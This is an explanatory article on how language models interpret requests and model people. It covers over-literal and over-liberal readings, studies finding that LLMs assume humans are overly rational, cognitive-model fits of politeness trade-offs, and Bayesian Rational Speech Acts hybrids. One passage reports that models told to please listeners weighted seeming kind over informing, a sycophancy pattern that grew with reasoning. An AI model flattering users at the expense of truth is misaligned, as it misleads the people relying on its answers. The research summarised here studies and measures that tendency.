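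Over-interpretation can be harder for a user to fix than literalism. If someone asks an assistant to correct the spelling in a letter and it does only that, they can easily ask for more. If it also rewrites two paragraphs because it infers that they want a warmer tone, they may not notice until they have sent the letter.

Developers have written rules against both errors. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says they should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal. Someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, they should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. They should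 also weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question, which is the calculation that gave 0.75 in the block game. These rules describe what developers want, but the block game shows that a model can still make either error.

### How rational do models expect people to be?

A listener can also wrongly assume that people choose more carefully than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked language models to predict people's choices between gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices in 9,831 such problems, and with the choices that had the higher average payout.

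People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices correlated with the rule at 0.94, but with the actual choices at only 0.61. Asking it to predict the choices of monkeys instead brought its answers closer to the human data. The other models tested were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3. Companies have since replaced all the models tested, including GPT-4o.

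Step-by-step reasoning also made the predictions more extreme. For GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but increased the average squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. The model predicted near-unanimous choices where people were divided, which resembles the effect of setting β too high.

(Taking the higher average payout isn't the only rational policy, since a cautious person may reasonably prefer a certain $5. Some of the gap between people and the rule may therefore reflect taste rather than error.)

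Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer what a person wants from what they chose, which is the step that matters most for interpreting requests. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people drew from the same 47 choices. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the model and its human judges shared the same bias. An assistant could therefore misread a careless user the way another person would, and an evaluation that treats human judgement as correct wouldn't detect the problem.

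A related test of newer models used a number-guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. With two thirds, the best choice is about 33 if everyone else guesses at random, about 22 if everyone else picks 33, and so on down to 0. The number a player picks therefore shows how many steps of reasoning they expect from the others. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) found that most models picked lower numbers than people had. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

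The models adjusted to their opponents. HSE University, where some of the researchers work, reports that a model picked a significantly higher number when it played against first-year undergraduates. The models expected other players to reason more than people typically do. But with two players, they failed to find the best strategy, which is to pick 0 because the lower number always wins.

Other recent studies have mixed results, partly because they address different questions. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models simulated participants in business experiments. In one experiment, people forecast a series in which recent changes were mostly noise. The ideal forecaster would have ignored these changes, but people adjusted their forecasts by 59% of the latest error. The models also overreacted, but less than people did. Across the experiments, the models' decisions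 were on average closer to ideal than people's.

Several studies from 2026 tested how models make their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering followed the axioms of rational choice more consistently than models that answered straight away. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that most of the frontier models it tested had attitudes to risk similar to people's. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that more advanced models became more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often gave fully rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

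A language model's own choices are weak evidence of how it models the people it talks to. A chess program that plays perfectly, for example, can still be trained to predict a beginner's mistakes. None of these studies repeats Liu and colleagues' prediction test on newer models, so it is unknown whether current models still expect people to be more rational than they are.

### Measuring what a model's words aim at

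Researchers can also fit a speaker model to a language model's own words. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues did this with Yoon's politeness model in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025). In Yoon's model, a speaker weighs being informative, being kind, and seeming both honest and kind. In a typical question, someone has tasted a friend's cake and privately given it between one and five stars. The language model picks what they would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers then found the weights and β that made the language model's answers most probable.

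One study tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at three levels of reasoning effort. It measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the models, as speakers, tried to appear informative rather than kind. A small amount of reasoning raised this score by 0.23, and more reasoning made no further difference. When a prompt told the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good, they shifted in the expected direction, but much further than people given the same goals.

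When told to make the listener feel good, the models put less weight on informing and more on seeming kind, while the weight on actual kindness stayed low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, flattering users at the expense of the truth. The pattern became stronger once the models reasoned a little. Murthy and colleagues suggest checking the result on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

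The method can also track how training changes a model. The researchers trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two sets of feedback with two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Even afterwards, the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the training method.

These weights describe the models' answers, but don't show that the models internally calculate anything like the politeness formula. As with the average listener in Franke and Degen's game, a formula can fit behaviour that comes from a different process. The weights could still help a developer find out before users do that a new version flatters more than the last one.

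### Adding Bayes' rule to a language model

Instead of hoping that a language model has learned a speaker model, developers can build one around it. Earlier systems of this kind needed somebody to list the possible messages and define what each one meant. *On the Same Wavelength?* gives both jobs to the language model. To interpret a clue, the system works as follows:

1. The language model estimates how probable each of 21 numbers on the scale is, given the clue. This replaces the literal listener.
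2. It writes one alternative clue for each of the 21 numbers, and estimates the probabilities for those clues too.
3. The Rational Speech Acts equations, with β = 1 and no message costs, work out how likely a speaker with each number in mind would be to choose the actual clue.
4. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each number.

The extra steps didn't significantly improve the guesses, and the quality of the alternative clues made little difference. The researchers think the main reason is that the language model's first guess is too concentrated. For example, suppose it gives one number a probability of 0.98 and another 0.01. If the alternatives favour the second number by 5 to 1, the first is still about 20 times as probable. With starting probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the same evidence would make the second number three times as probable as the first.

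The large models may also already account for the alternatives. In that case, the "literal" listener isn't literal, and applying the equations partly counts the same evidence twice.

Bayesian inference helped much more when the system had to write clues. The language model proposed 32 clues, and the system chose among them with this rule:

P(clue | number) ∝ P(the model writes the clue | number) × P(a listener guesses the number | clue)

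This favours clues that come naturally and that a listener would understand, much like the earlier speaker model, which penalises common wordings less. The table shows how far, on average, listeners' guesses were from the true number for clues by Qwen3 32B and by people.

| Who wrote the clue | Human listeners | Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Model, answering directly | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Model, reasoning first | 14.2 | 12.3 |
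| Model, answering directly, with Bayesian step | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| Model, reasoning first, with Bayesian step | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| People | 9.0 | 9.9 |

When the same model acted as the listener, the Bayesian clues appeared to work better than people's clues. Human listeners still did best with clues written by people. The system had chosen clues that suited its own model of a listener, which differed somewhat from how people listen.

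The main advantage of such hybrids is that developers can inspect and change the assumptions. They can read the alternatives, lower β for hurried users, or add a separate estimate of how reliable each speaker is, as the block game required. A language model alone can explain itself in words, but the explanation may be wrong, as the models' false comments about Lisa show. A hybrid is still only partly transparent, because the probabilities in its equations come from a neural network.

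Hybrids also take more computation. To interpret one clue on the number scale, the language model has to write 21 other clues and estimate probabilities for all 22. The computation grows with the number of possible meanings, and an ordinary request has far more than 21.

The hardest problem is covering the range of meanings and messages people might use. Bila and colleagues contrast modular systems, which keep literal meaning and inference separate, with models that learn everything together from data. A modular system can switch off an inference for one speaker without affecting the literal meaning, but it can handle only the meanings and messages that a person or program has listed. CLIPS, for instance, used a language model to connect commands with ordinary sentences, but its planner still needed a list of possible goals.

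A language model could supply more of that structure by writing the agent model too. For the visitor at the locked door, it would list the possible goals, the beliefs about the door and the plans that follow from them, then estimate how common each is. Bayes' rule would combine these estimates into an answer, and anyone who disagreed could see which estimate to dispute. But if the language model left out visitors who believe the door is open, the calculation couldn't consider them. Murthy and colleagues met a simpler version of this problem when they tried to extend their method beyond eight fixed remarks. Smaller models couldn't write alternatives that covered the full range from one star to five.
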